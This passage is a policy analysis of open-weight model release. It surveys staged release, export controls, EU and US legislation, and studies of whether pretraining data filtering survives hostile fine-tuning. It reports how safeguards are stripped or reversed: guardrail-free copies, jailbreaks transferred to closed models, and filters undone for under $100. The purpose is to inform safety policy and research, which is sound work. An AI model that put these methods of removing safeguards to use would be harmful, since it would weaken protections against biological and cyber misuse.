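Hardware is a more serious obstacle. In *GLM-5.3*, Cornelißen (2026) puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes and calls the barrier brutal. An ordinary laptop can't meet that requirement, but a criminal group could rent servers that do. The model card has shown more than 410,000 downloads in a month and lists 37 compressed versions.

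People disagreed about how alarming this was. On 17 August Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which competes with Z.AI, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The DeepLearning.AI article suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, citing a joint test by the American and British AI institutes of Kimi K3, another leading Chinese open model. In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never managed the most severe kind of attack, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable closed models managed it in an average of 20 with their safeguards off. This is reassuring only about Kimi K3, because GLM-5.3 scored far higher on the same benchmark, 54.4% against 32.2%.

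### Objections and replies

One objection to staged release is that it ends in the same irreversible step as releasing a tool openly at once. Developers may also learn little about the last stage from the earlier ones, because vetted partners in a controlled setting behave differently from strangers with their own copies. A developer who monitors API requests can learn how users jailbreak a model, but not how they would tamper with a copy of it.

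Özcan and colleagues can reply that their proposal does not oblige a developer to reach the last stage. A model can remain with verified researchers or in a sandbox for as long as the evidence requires. Tse and colleagues likewise say that the question is often which channel to use rather than whether to release. This is a fair answer in principle, but Z.AI announced the approximate release date along with the tests, and a company that has promised its customers a download in two weeks will find it awkward to report a bad result.

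Defenders can still use the time gained to repair software, and the developer can use it to simulate the tampering that outsiders will try. The extra time helps more against hacking than against biological weapons.

A deeper problem is that the risk from a yellow-zone model is tolerable only while the extra measures work, and most of them stop working once the weights are public. Green-zone models avoid this problem because they are safe enough even without their safeguards. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that safety training is the only mitigation that still works after the weights are released, and that a small number of harmful examples can undo it.

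In response, Tse and colleagues ask developers to report a wider margin of uncertainty for open models and to combine several defences. They trust filtering dangerous material out of the training data most, though how long that protection lasts is disputed. They also argue that ordinary filters are useful even though anyone can switch them off, because they prevent accidents and deter unskilled users.

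These replies justify a partial release better than a full one. Before fully opening a yellow-zone model, the developer ought to show that it has become a green-zone model, either because tests found it less dangerous than feared or because society has become better prepared. Z.AI may have had such evidence for GLM-5.3, but it didn't include any in the model card. Tse and colleagues cite the release approvingly but don't say which zone the model was in.

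Comparisons with existing models create another problem. OpenAI released gpt-oss because it added no danger beyond what was already available, but Petropoulos and colleagues object that this standard shifts as new models are released. If each developer accepts a model that is only slightly riskier than the last one, the total risk can rise substantially without anyone having approved it. Tse and colleagues recognise this and recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend, but they don't say who should carry out the reviews or what a single company should do if the trend looks bad.

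A voluntary framework binds only the companies that adopt it. Özcan and colleagues complain that Meta published its Llama 4 models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. A careful company's restraint also achieves little if a rival publishes an equivalent model the same month. OpenAI faced a mild form of this problem with GPT-2 in 2019, and there are many more capable developers now.

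Supporters of tiers mostly agree, and they see voluntary rules as a first step towards shared standards and eventually law. Tse and colleagues note that European Union rules already require developers of open models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. Other governments may follow. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought a change in Chinese regulation might be imminent, and Axios wrote in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Until they do, the framework's main practical use is probably to give outsiders something specific to ask for when Z.AI or a competitor publishes its next model.

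Özcan and colleagues also accept that tiers may not always lead to openness. As models become more capable, some may be too dangerous for any tier, and most of the world would then have no access to them. They see this as a natural consequence of taking the evidence seriously, and think it may be the safest course.

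## The view that some models should not be released openly

The third view is that a few of the most capable models should stay closed, perhaps for a year or two and perhaps for good, and that the developer should not always make that decision. Almost nobody in this debate wants to end open release altogether. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the fullest early case for this view in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that, for most software and AI, open publication had until then done far more good than harm. But they expected models to appear soon for which the risks of open publication would outweigh the benefits, and they argued that developers should not publish these, "at least not initially".

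### What a developer gives up by publishing

Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot recall or repair the copies. The developer can release a corrected version, but criminals will ignore it, and Seger and colleagues point out that harmless users have a reason to ignore it too. A safety update usually removes one of the model's abilities, so an artist who uses an image generator to draw nudes may prefer to keep the old version.

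Even if a safeguard stops 999 people out of 1,000, it gives little protection if the other person removes it and posts the altered model online. Petropoulos and colleagues report that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with every guardrail deliberately removed. Such copies are cheap to use. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost Meta between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while anyone could rent the machines to run it for about $4 an hour.

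Publishing a model's weights can also weaken the safeguards of closed models. Seger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used the weights of two open models to automatically develop a jailbreak that also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Supporters of openness reply that publication helps defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues test this claim with questions from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether each side can use it, how many people will work on defences, whether a good fix exists, and whether it will reach those who need it. Publishing an ordinary software flaw favours defenders by these criteria, because attackers tend to find flaws on their own, a patch usually solves the problem, and automatic updates deliver it. The case for publishing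 is weaker for a flaw in an AI model, since developers often can't locate the cause and can't update copies that others have downloaded. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative, and the balance will differ between models and uses.

They also thought that the models of 2023 probably fell short of the most extreme dangers. That judgement is now dated. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, notes that leading developers and the British and American AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. The attack in the title is still hypothetical, so the paper supports caution but does not show how likely the harm is.

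The last argument for this view is that closed models can provide many of the benefits of openness by other means. Developers could give independently chosen auditors special access, pay outsiders who report dangerous behaviour, and let the public influence how companies build and use AI. These measures seem adequate for much safety research, but they do little to make users independent of the developer, because a broadcaster or hospital that uses a closed model still relies on the company's server, however many auditors have inspected the model.

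### When waiting is worth the cost

A developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later, and the value of that option depends on what the developer expects to learn while waiting.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company has finished a model that will be useful for five years. Publishing the weights would bring 10 more units of benefit a year than offering only a hosted service. There is a 4% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it would cause 1,000 units of harm. If the company waits a year, its tests will reveal the danger in 60% of the cases where it exists, and the company will then keep the model closed.

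Publishing at once brings 50 units of benefit and an expected 40 units of harm, for a net benefit of 10. If the company waits, it loses the first year's benefits. It then has a 2.4% chance of finding the danger and a 1.6% chance of missing it, so it publishes in 97.6% of cases. The expected benefit is about 39 units and the expected harm is 16, for a net benefit of 23, so waiting is clearly better.

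If the chance of danger is only 1%, publishing at once gives 40 units and waiting gives about 36, so it is better to publish at once.

More generally, let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *q* the share of dangers that a year of testing would reveal, and *H* the harm. Let *b* be the benefit lost during the year and *B* the benefit of the remaining years. Waiting is better when

*p* × *q* × (*H* − *B*) > *b*

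With the numbers above, a year's delay is better than publishing at once if *p* is higher than about 1.7%. Nobody can yet tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk for a real model, which helps explain why sensible people disagree. The quality of the tests matters as much as the size of the risk. If a year of testing would reveal only a tenth of dangers, publishing at once is better than this kind of delay even at 4%. A year's delay can also reduce *H* by giving society time to prepare.

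The example favors waiting in one respect, because it assumes that the company will publish the model if the tests find nothing. A company that earns money from a closed model may never decide to publish it. Some losses from delay are also permanent, as when a patient dies before researchers can use the model to find a treatment. On the other hand, adding up expected units gives no extra weight to avoiding a catastrophe, and many people would want to give it some.

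### A developer's own choice

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations to secure their own software. Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

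Anthropic was able to start with a small group and widen access two months later because it had kept control of the weights. The case shows that a developer may want limits even on hosted access, which is a much smaller step than publishing the weights. It is weaker evidence about whether a company would give up a planned open release, since Anthropic sells access to its Claude models and does not publish their weights.

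### Export controls

Three days after that launch, the US government intervened. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. The security company Corgea says the government lifted the controls after three weeks.

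If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have had no effect on copies already in use, which illustrates the argument that open release is irreversible. But a supporter of openness can draw the opposite lesson from the same events, because law-abiding customers lost a tool overnight because of one official letter. LawAI, apparently commenting on this episode, objected that the government had improvised with powers never designed for such systems and had given the company no due process.

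Export law is poorly suited to open weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that restricted exports of certain closed models' weights but exempted published weights. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. An article in Just Security argues that extending controls to open models would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded one, which would destroy open access. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) goes further and argues that policymakers should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims and have serious drawbacks.

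Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right points, but agrees that the developer loses control at publication. An export licence for an American open-weight model would therefore have to come before the upload, and refusing one would in practice ban publication. Lawmakers who want such a ban would do better to write one openly, with a stated test of danger and a right of appeal.

### What European law says

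The European Union's AI Act (2024) doesn't forbid publishing model weights. It partly exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from its requirements. They don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and business customers, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The exemption does not apply to a model that poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. From that point, the developer of an open model has the same duties as the developer of a closed one. Besides the tests and incident reports that Tse and colleagues mention, these include reducing the risks and protecting the model from theft.

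The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web, it can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a developer withdraw or recall a model. A recall order for an open-weight model would stop further official downloads but would not retrieve copies people already have. The Commission's influence is therefore greatest between the notification and the release, although the Act does not require developers to wait for its approval.

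### What American policy and the proposed laws say

In August 2026 the White House exempted open American models from its new guidelines for government testing. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the guidelines covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, which their makers would voluntarily submit for government tests before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, described the same exemption. If the concern is irreversibility, the exemption is backwards, because a company can still correct a fault that the government misses in a closed model.

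Policy has tightened since then. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in December that the administration's approach already amounted to approval before release. They also compared three bills in Congress, none of which is law yet.

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts a model as deployed when a developer makes it available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes open release. It also lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment big enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable contribution, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

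The July bill would not ban open weights, but a developer could not rely on tests of the hosted version alone. A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to set the criteria for substantial modifications, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), and the bill's effect would depend largely on those criteria.

The bill also affects whether developers can excuse each release by pointing to the last one. It disregards dangerous information only if that information is already public from a source other than another foundation model, so a company could not defend its model's answers merely by showing that a rival's model gives the same ones. However, a separate clause on weapons counts only assistance that is "not publicly available", and a lawyer might argue that an existing open model has made the assistance public.

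The main duties apply only to companies that, over three years, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure. They would not cover a cheaper model with the same dangerous ability. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

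Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service reported on 3 December, would require a licence before the release of an advanced model. If the requirement covers downloads, it would address the argument that such releases need to be assessed beforehand because they cannot be reversed.

The SAFE AI Act is still a draft. Hashim and colleagues say it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Act's sponsors promise emergency power to stop dangerous models but do not mention open weights. Such a power could work before a model is published, but afterwards it could only reach companies that host or run the model. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the other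 measures would take 18 months.

A narrower bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Developers cannot do this to copies on other people's computers, so a strict reading would rule out open release of any model the bill covers, whether or not its sponsors intend that.

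Any American licensing law may also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free-speech protections into a licensing system anyway.

### If other countries publish anyway

American or European limits on open release do not bind Chinese laboratories. An August article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build a leading model, so they will adapt whichever open one they can get. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares China's strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, which was to give away one part, sell everything around it and profit from the resulting dependence.

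This objection is serious, but it proves less than it seems to. If a rival in the invented example publishes an equally good model tomorrow, both the harm and the benefits of an open model will occur whatever the company does. If the two models are perfect substitutes, the company's decision matters less, but the better choice stays the same. The objection succeeds when the rival's model reproduces a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. That may often be true, since an attacker needs only one capable model, while a hospital may refuse to use one from a country it distrusts.

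A temporary limit can also be worthwhile. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from at least $4.6 million in 2020 to about $450,000 in 2022, so others will eventually reproduce almost any model. If open models trail closed ones by a few months, a limit can delay open access by about that long. The delay helps if defenders use it to repair software, as the organisations with Mythos Preview were meant to do, but it helps much less if nobody prepares.

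Other countries may accept some restraint. An article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States cannot regulate because China will not. It also rejects the idea that the United States can stay ahead by denying rivals its best models, so it does not support export controls. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing it, which is a small sign that a Chinese company will sometimes hold back.

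MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would make safety testing mandatory for every model, whatever its origin. Tech Policy Press similarly calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but sees no reason to exempt such models from duties to reduce risk. Such rules could govern what American companies build on and host, but they would not stop a determined person from downloading a model file from abroad.

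### Leaks and copies

Closed models can also leak. Meta initially gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them publicly online within about a week. Seger and colleagues expected such leaks to be frequent because people can share the file of weights easily and without leaving a trace.

The LLaMA leak counts most against limited downloads, where many people outside the company hold a copy. A model kept on the developer's servers can leak in fewer ways. It could still be stolen, but a thief who spent heavily to get it may well keep it private, which is dangerous but doesn't give everyone access. The July FRONTIER Act would require large developers to protect unpublished weights and would treat unauthorised access to them as a critical safety incident.

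Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights by training a new model on its answers, a method called distillation. Tech Policy Press reports that some American officials wanted restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of closed American ones. A company can look for customers who collect answers in bulk, but the allegations suggest that it may not catch them in time. Keeping a model closed may therefore delay an open equivalent by less than its developer hopes, and a government that counts on the delay would need to know how good the company's security is.

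## Does leaving dangerous material out of the training data last?

Of the safeguards that stay inside a model's published weights, specialists trust training-data filtering most. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists it as one of the two most important techniques for open models, alongside audits with full access to the weights. But the evidence on how long it lasts seems mixed. In 2025 one team's filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, but in 2026 another team undid a similar filter for less than $80.

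### Why ignorance should outlast refusal

Language models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training, when they learn to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. Developers usually add refusal training afterwards, which changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Someone with the weights can often undo the refusal training with a little fine-tuning.

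A model that never learned a subject has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to release. The attacker has to teach it the missing facts, which takes computing power and text that contains those facts.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may not make much difference, for two reasons. First, filters miss some of it, and models can learn from small amounts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from short phrases quoted on English web pages. Second, a filtered model still has broad general knowledge. If it has learned the vocabulary and principles of ordinary biology, the missing part may be small and quick to teach.

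### The Deep Ignorance experiments

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, larger than those in comparable public studies of the time. The researchers, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried to keep the models ignorant of biology relevant to weapons. They measured this with related questions that were harmless in themselves.

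Their filter has two stages. In the first, a simple program searches every document in the training collection for keywords such as "pathogen". A language model compiled the list of keywords from about 24,000 scientific documents. About 92% of documents contain too few of these words to raise suspicion, so they go straight into the training data. This stage takes very little compute because the search doesn't use an AI model.

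The remaining documents go to a classifier, a small language model that sorts text into categories. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on roughly 198,000 examples, including threat-related documents and ordinary biology that experts had labelled. It estimates how likely each document is to be threat-related, and the program discards those that score above a threshold. This keeps many harmless documents that mention pathogens. The classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model.

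Each model then trained on 550 billion tokens, with extra scientific and instructional text in the last 50 billion. One model got the unfiltered collection. For the models with the strongest filter, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search had caught, between 8% and 9% of the total, including a good deal of harmless biology. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase only, where it removed about 5% of documents.

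Measuring what the models didn't know was hard because always choosing the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test scores 46%, while blind guessing among four options would score 25%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

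The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of threat-related scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. In an online post, O'Brien wrote that the models could improve but stayed well below the unfiltered one. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected only by methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text, which can accidentally destroy other safeguards, did not restore any of the missing knowledge.

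Casper told the University of Oxford that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This is too strong, since the scores did rise. O'Brien and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they say that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost.

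Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) later retested two of the published models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that the filtered model's advantage could vanish or even reverse for technical reasons unrelated to the information in either model, so missing information does not by itself guarantee slow recovery. Their runs were short and don't show what a full recovery would require, but the results make the original comparison a less reliable guide to what a skilled attacker would face.

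### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents discards harmless sentences that share a page with dangerous ones, and lets through dangerous sentences on mostly harmless pages. Rathi and Radford measured both errors in a collection of educational web pages, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their document filter marked 18% of pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical. About 77% of all pages contained at least one medical token.

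Their alternative is to filter token by token. Because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, their classifier uses the text on both sides of it. The developer can then either mask or remove the marked tokens. With masking, the model still processes them as context but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a blank marker replaces them, so the model never processes them.

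Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect as a slowdown. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of computing *C* reaches a certain loss on medical text, where loss measures how badly a model predicts. Suppose an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with a smaller amount, *C*₀. The slowdown is then

*C* / *C*₀

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The model trained with token removal was no better at medicine than an unfiltered one trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing. It scored about as well as chance on two medical exams, while its scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects. The slowdown grew steadily with model size because larger unfiltered models learn much more medicine from the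 same kind of text.

The figure of 7,000 describes how little the model knows when training ends. An attacker does not need 7,000 times the resources to restore the missing knowledge. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one, token removal required 13 times as many tokens as a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Document filtering required only 1.5 times as many as unlearning.

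In the same study, waiting until 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective, so developers who use the method need to start early. The filtered models could still learn to refuse questions about the material they hadn't been trained on. After refusal training, models with token removal declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model did worse because it refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

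Filtering depends on accurate labels. Even a small increase in labelling errors weakened the filter considerably, although a stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier while somewhat reducing the model's other abilities. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a more severe case, in which half the training data had no labels. The filter had to let all the unlabelled data through, and the resulting models were as good at the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. A developer who filters carefully in English but misses the same material in other languages might get a similar result.

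### Viral proteins

Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, report that both models then did worse on tests involving viruses. Some of the same researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of material its developers had excluded, and the model regained some of the missing ability. No one can say how much, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

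Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) solved that problem in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training both the filtered and unfiltered models themselves. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by filling in hidden amino acids, much as a text model learns to predict words. The researchers copied the design of ESM-2, a widely used model family, and built it in five sizes: 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. Every model processed about 315 billion tokens during training.

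The team compared four filters. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect people. The second removed proteins from all viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the third removed proteins from all viruses. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms. At 3 billion parameters, the team had the resources to train only models with the two broadest filters and one with no filter.

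The researchers then gave the models three tasks. The first was to fill in hidden amino acids. The second was to rank mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers compared these rankings with laboratory measurements. The third was to work out which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds.

On the first task, filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, as intended, while their loss on other proteins changed by at most 0.008 nats (the unit of loss). At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats and the broadest, which removed 42 times as many proteins, raised it by 0.161, so much of the benefit came from removing a small, well-chosen set.

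On the second task, only the two largest sizes showed a clear drop for viral proteins. The correlation between the models' rankings and the laboratory results fell by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered model but by only 0.071 in a model trained without viruses. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both. On the third task, accuracy on viral proteins fell by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points in the three largest sizes.

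These averages combine quite uneven results across virus families. Retroviruses alone accounted for more than three-quarters of the damage to the largest model's predictions of viral sequences. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the model's ranking of mutations had got worse. A filter can therefore look effective on average but have little effect on the model's abilities with a particular virus.

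Finally, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed. This restored almost all of the models' performance on the first two tasks. The most expensive case, the largest model on the first task, took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a common AI chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. It used less than half a percent of the computing that trained the model. The researchers also tested the 650-million-parameter model on non-viral proteins and found it had become slightly worse, but the loss was tiny compared with what it had regained on viral ones.

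The study has limits, most of which the researchers point out. They trained each model only once and used a single design that is relatively weak on viruses. Longer training would probably have widened the gap that fine-tuning had to close. The tasks also measure prediction, and nobody has established how a better score translates into a greater ability to cause harm. Even with these limits, $80 does not look like a serious obstacle. The researchers evidently thought the result could be misused, since they withheld the models, the removed data and the fine-tuning code.

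### Steps, dollars and data

The language-model filter looks no more expensive to reverse than the protein one. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in rented chips, and they conclude that reversing that filter would take less than $100. They assume that suitable data is readily available, and they note that some attackers may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. The $50 estimate seems sound, but the $100 conclusion goes too far because the filtered models were still well behind when the attack ended. Even so, on the same assumptions, an attack ten times as long would cost only about $500.

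| | Threat-related biology in a language model (6.9 billion parameters) | Viral proteins in a protein model (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps | Up to about 1.4 billion tokens in fewer, larger steps |
| Computing | About $50 a run | $47 to $79 |
| Suitable data | A specialist collection, which cost over $200,000 to make together with its test questions | Mostly public already |
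| Result | Partial recovery | Almost complete recovery |

Counting steps is useful for ranking safeguards under the same attack. If one model's safeguards fail after a few hundred steps and another's still hold after 10,000, the second model is better protected. But the count is a poor measure of how much compute an attacker needs, and the number of tokens per step varies between studies. A step in the protein study covered about eight times as many tokens as a step in *Deep Ignorance*.

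The dollar figures are more informative, but they leave out the cost of the data, which O'Brien and colleagues think may be the real bottleneck. The $200,000 in the table paid for material that its makers designed to be fairly harmless, and a collection that taught dangerous skills would need rarer expertise. That sum also covered the test questions, so it probably overstates the cost of the text alone. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to pay tens of thousands of dollars and find experts willing to help. They add that the link between the effort put into such a collection and its effect on a model is poorly understood.

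This explains most of the apparent contradiction. Computing is cheap in both cases, so filtering gives real protection when the missing material is scarce but very little when an attacker can download it. The protein models were also fine-tuned several times as much, relative to their original training, as the language models were, so the recovery in *Deep Ignorance* may have been partial only because the attack stopped early.

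If data is the real barrier, access to it could be restricted. Bloomfield and colleagues propose doing this through five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest would cover almost all biological data, without restrictions. Higher levels would cover newly created data from which a model could learn what makes a virus more dangerous, with stricter access at each level. For the most sensitive data, approved scientists would run their programs on a secure computer and take away only results that had passed a check. During a serious outbreak, the restrictions on data about that pathogen would lapse so that laboratories could share it quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that these controls would make releasing models openly less worrying, because an attacker would lack the data to fine-tune them.

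The protein study offers this plan some support. When the researchers left out particular viral families, the models generally stayed weak on those families, and training on other families didn't close the gap. But further training on permitted data restored part of the lost skill at ranking mutations, so controlling the dangerous data would not fully prevent a model from gaining that skill. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that some models can predict from sequences alone how well viruses will function, without the more sensitive measurements that their upper levels would protect. A great many sequences are already public, and rules about new data would not affect them. Controlling data would also not help once a capable team had restored a model's missing skills and posted the result.

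### Whether size helps

Most of these experiments used small models, so a developer of large ones needs to know whether recovery takes more or less fine-tuning as models grow. Their results seem to conflict. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more.

The disagreement comes largely from how the two teams trained their models. Rathi and Radford followed the usual practice of giving larger models more training data, so the same amount of fine-tuning was a smaller share of the original training for larger models. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 315 billion tokens. In absolute terms, the computing needed to restore the missing knowledge in their models rose steeply, from less than 0.04 exaFLOPs for the two smallest to between 14 and 24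 for the largest (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations).

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated both document and token filtering on medical text and counted the tokens needed to undo each. Document filtering took about 130,000 tokens to undo in a model with 113 million parameters and about 100,000 in one with 1.03 billion. As a share of pretraining, that number fell more than tenfold. But a larger model needs more computing to process each token, so the total computing still rose about sevenfold. Token filtering took more tokens to undo, and the number rose with model size from about 160,000 to 230,000, though a stricter filter on the largest model may account for some of the increase. At the prices in the protein study, each of these attacks would cost less than a cent.

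That figure is surprising, given that 305 million tokens failed to restore the *Deep Ignorance* models fully. Part of the explanation must be that the two studies defined recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as restored once it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer factual questions. A model may pick up the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them. Glarou and Jaggi saw a sign of this in models whose medical knowledge they had also actively suppressed during pretraining. These models met the standard for predicting text but then did worse on medical questions than models that had only been filtered. Tests based on text prediction alone therefore probably make filtering look more fragile than it is.

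Roland and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 5 billion parameters on only about half a million tokens each and found that the larger ones regained less of what the filter had removed. This is encouraging but not surprising, because half a million tokens is less data relative to a larger model's size. The researchers say that an attacker with much more data or computing power should expect at least a partial recovery.

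Together, the studies suggest that the absolute computing cost of restoring a model rises with its size but starts very low. If the cost for protein models grew in proportion to the number of parameters, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost several thousand dollars, which a criminal group could still afford. That projection is crude, since such a model would be a hundred times larger than the largest protein model tested. Biological models are usually much smaller than that, so their size offers little protection.

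The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford worry that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether models that learn more from each example will need ever more thorough filtering.

### What filtering cannot remove

A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another AI model and tested their models on them with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. A safeguard that makes a model worse at using such passages reduced the problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

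This matters most for AI agents that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the material anyway, so the model would add little. That argument is convincing for a single fact on a single page, but less so when the model can gather scattered results, work out how they fit together and explain them to a beginner, which ordinary search doesn't do.

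Filtering has worked best on large bodies of precise knowledge, such as a whole field of science, which a model can acquire only from a limited set of documents. It has worked poorly on general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that models whose developers had filtered out toxic text weren't consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, which it can't do with an obscure laboratory result. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has also worked poorly on some very narrow scientific topics.

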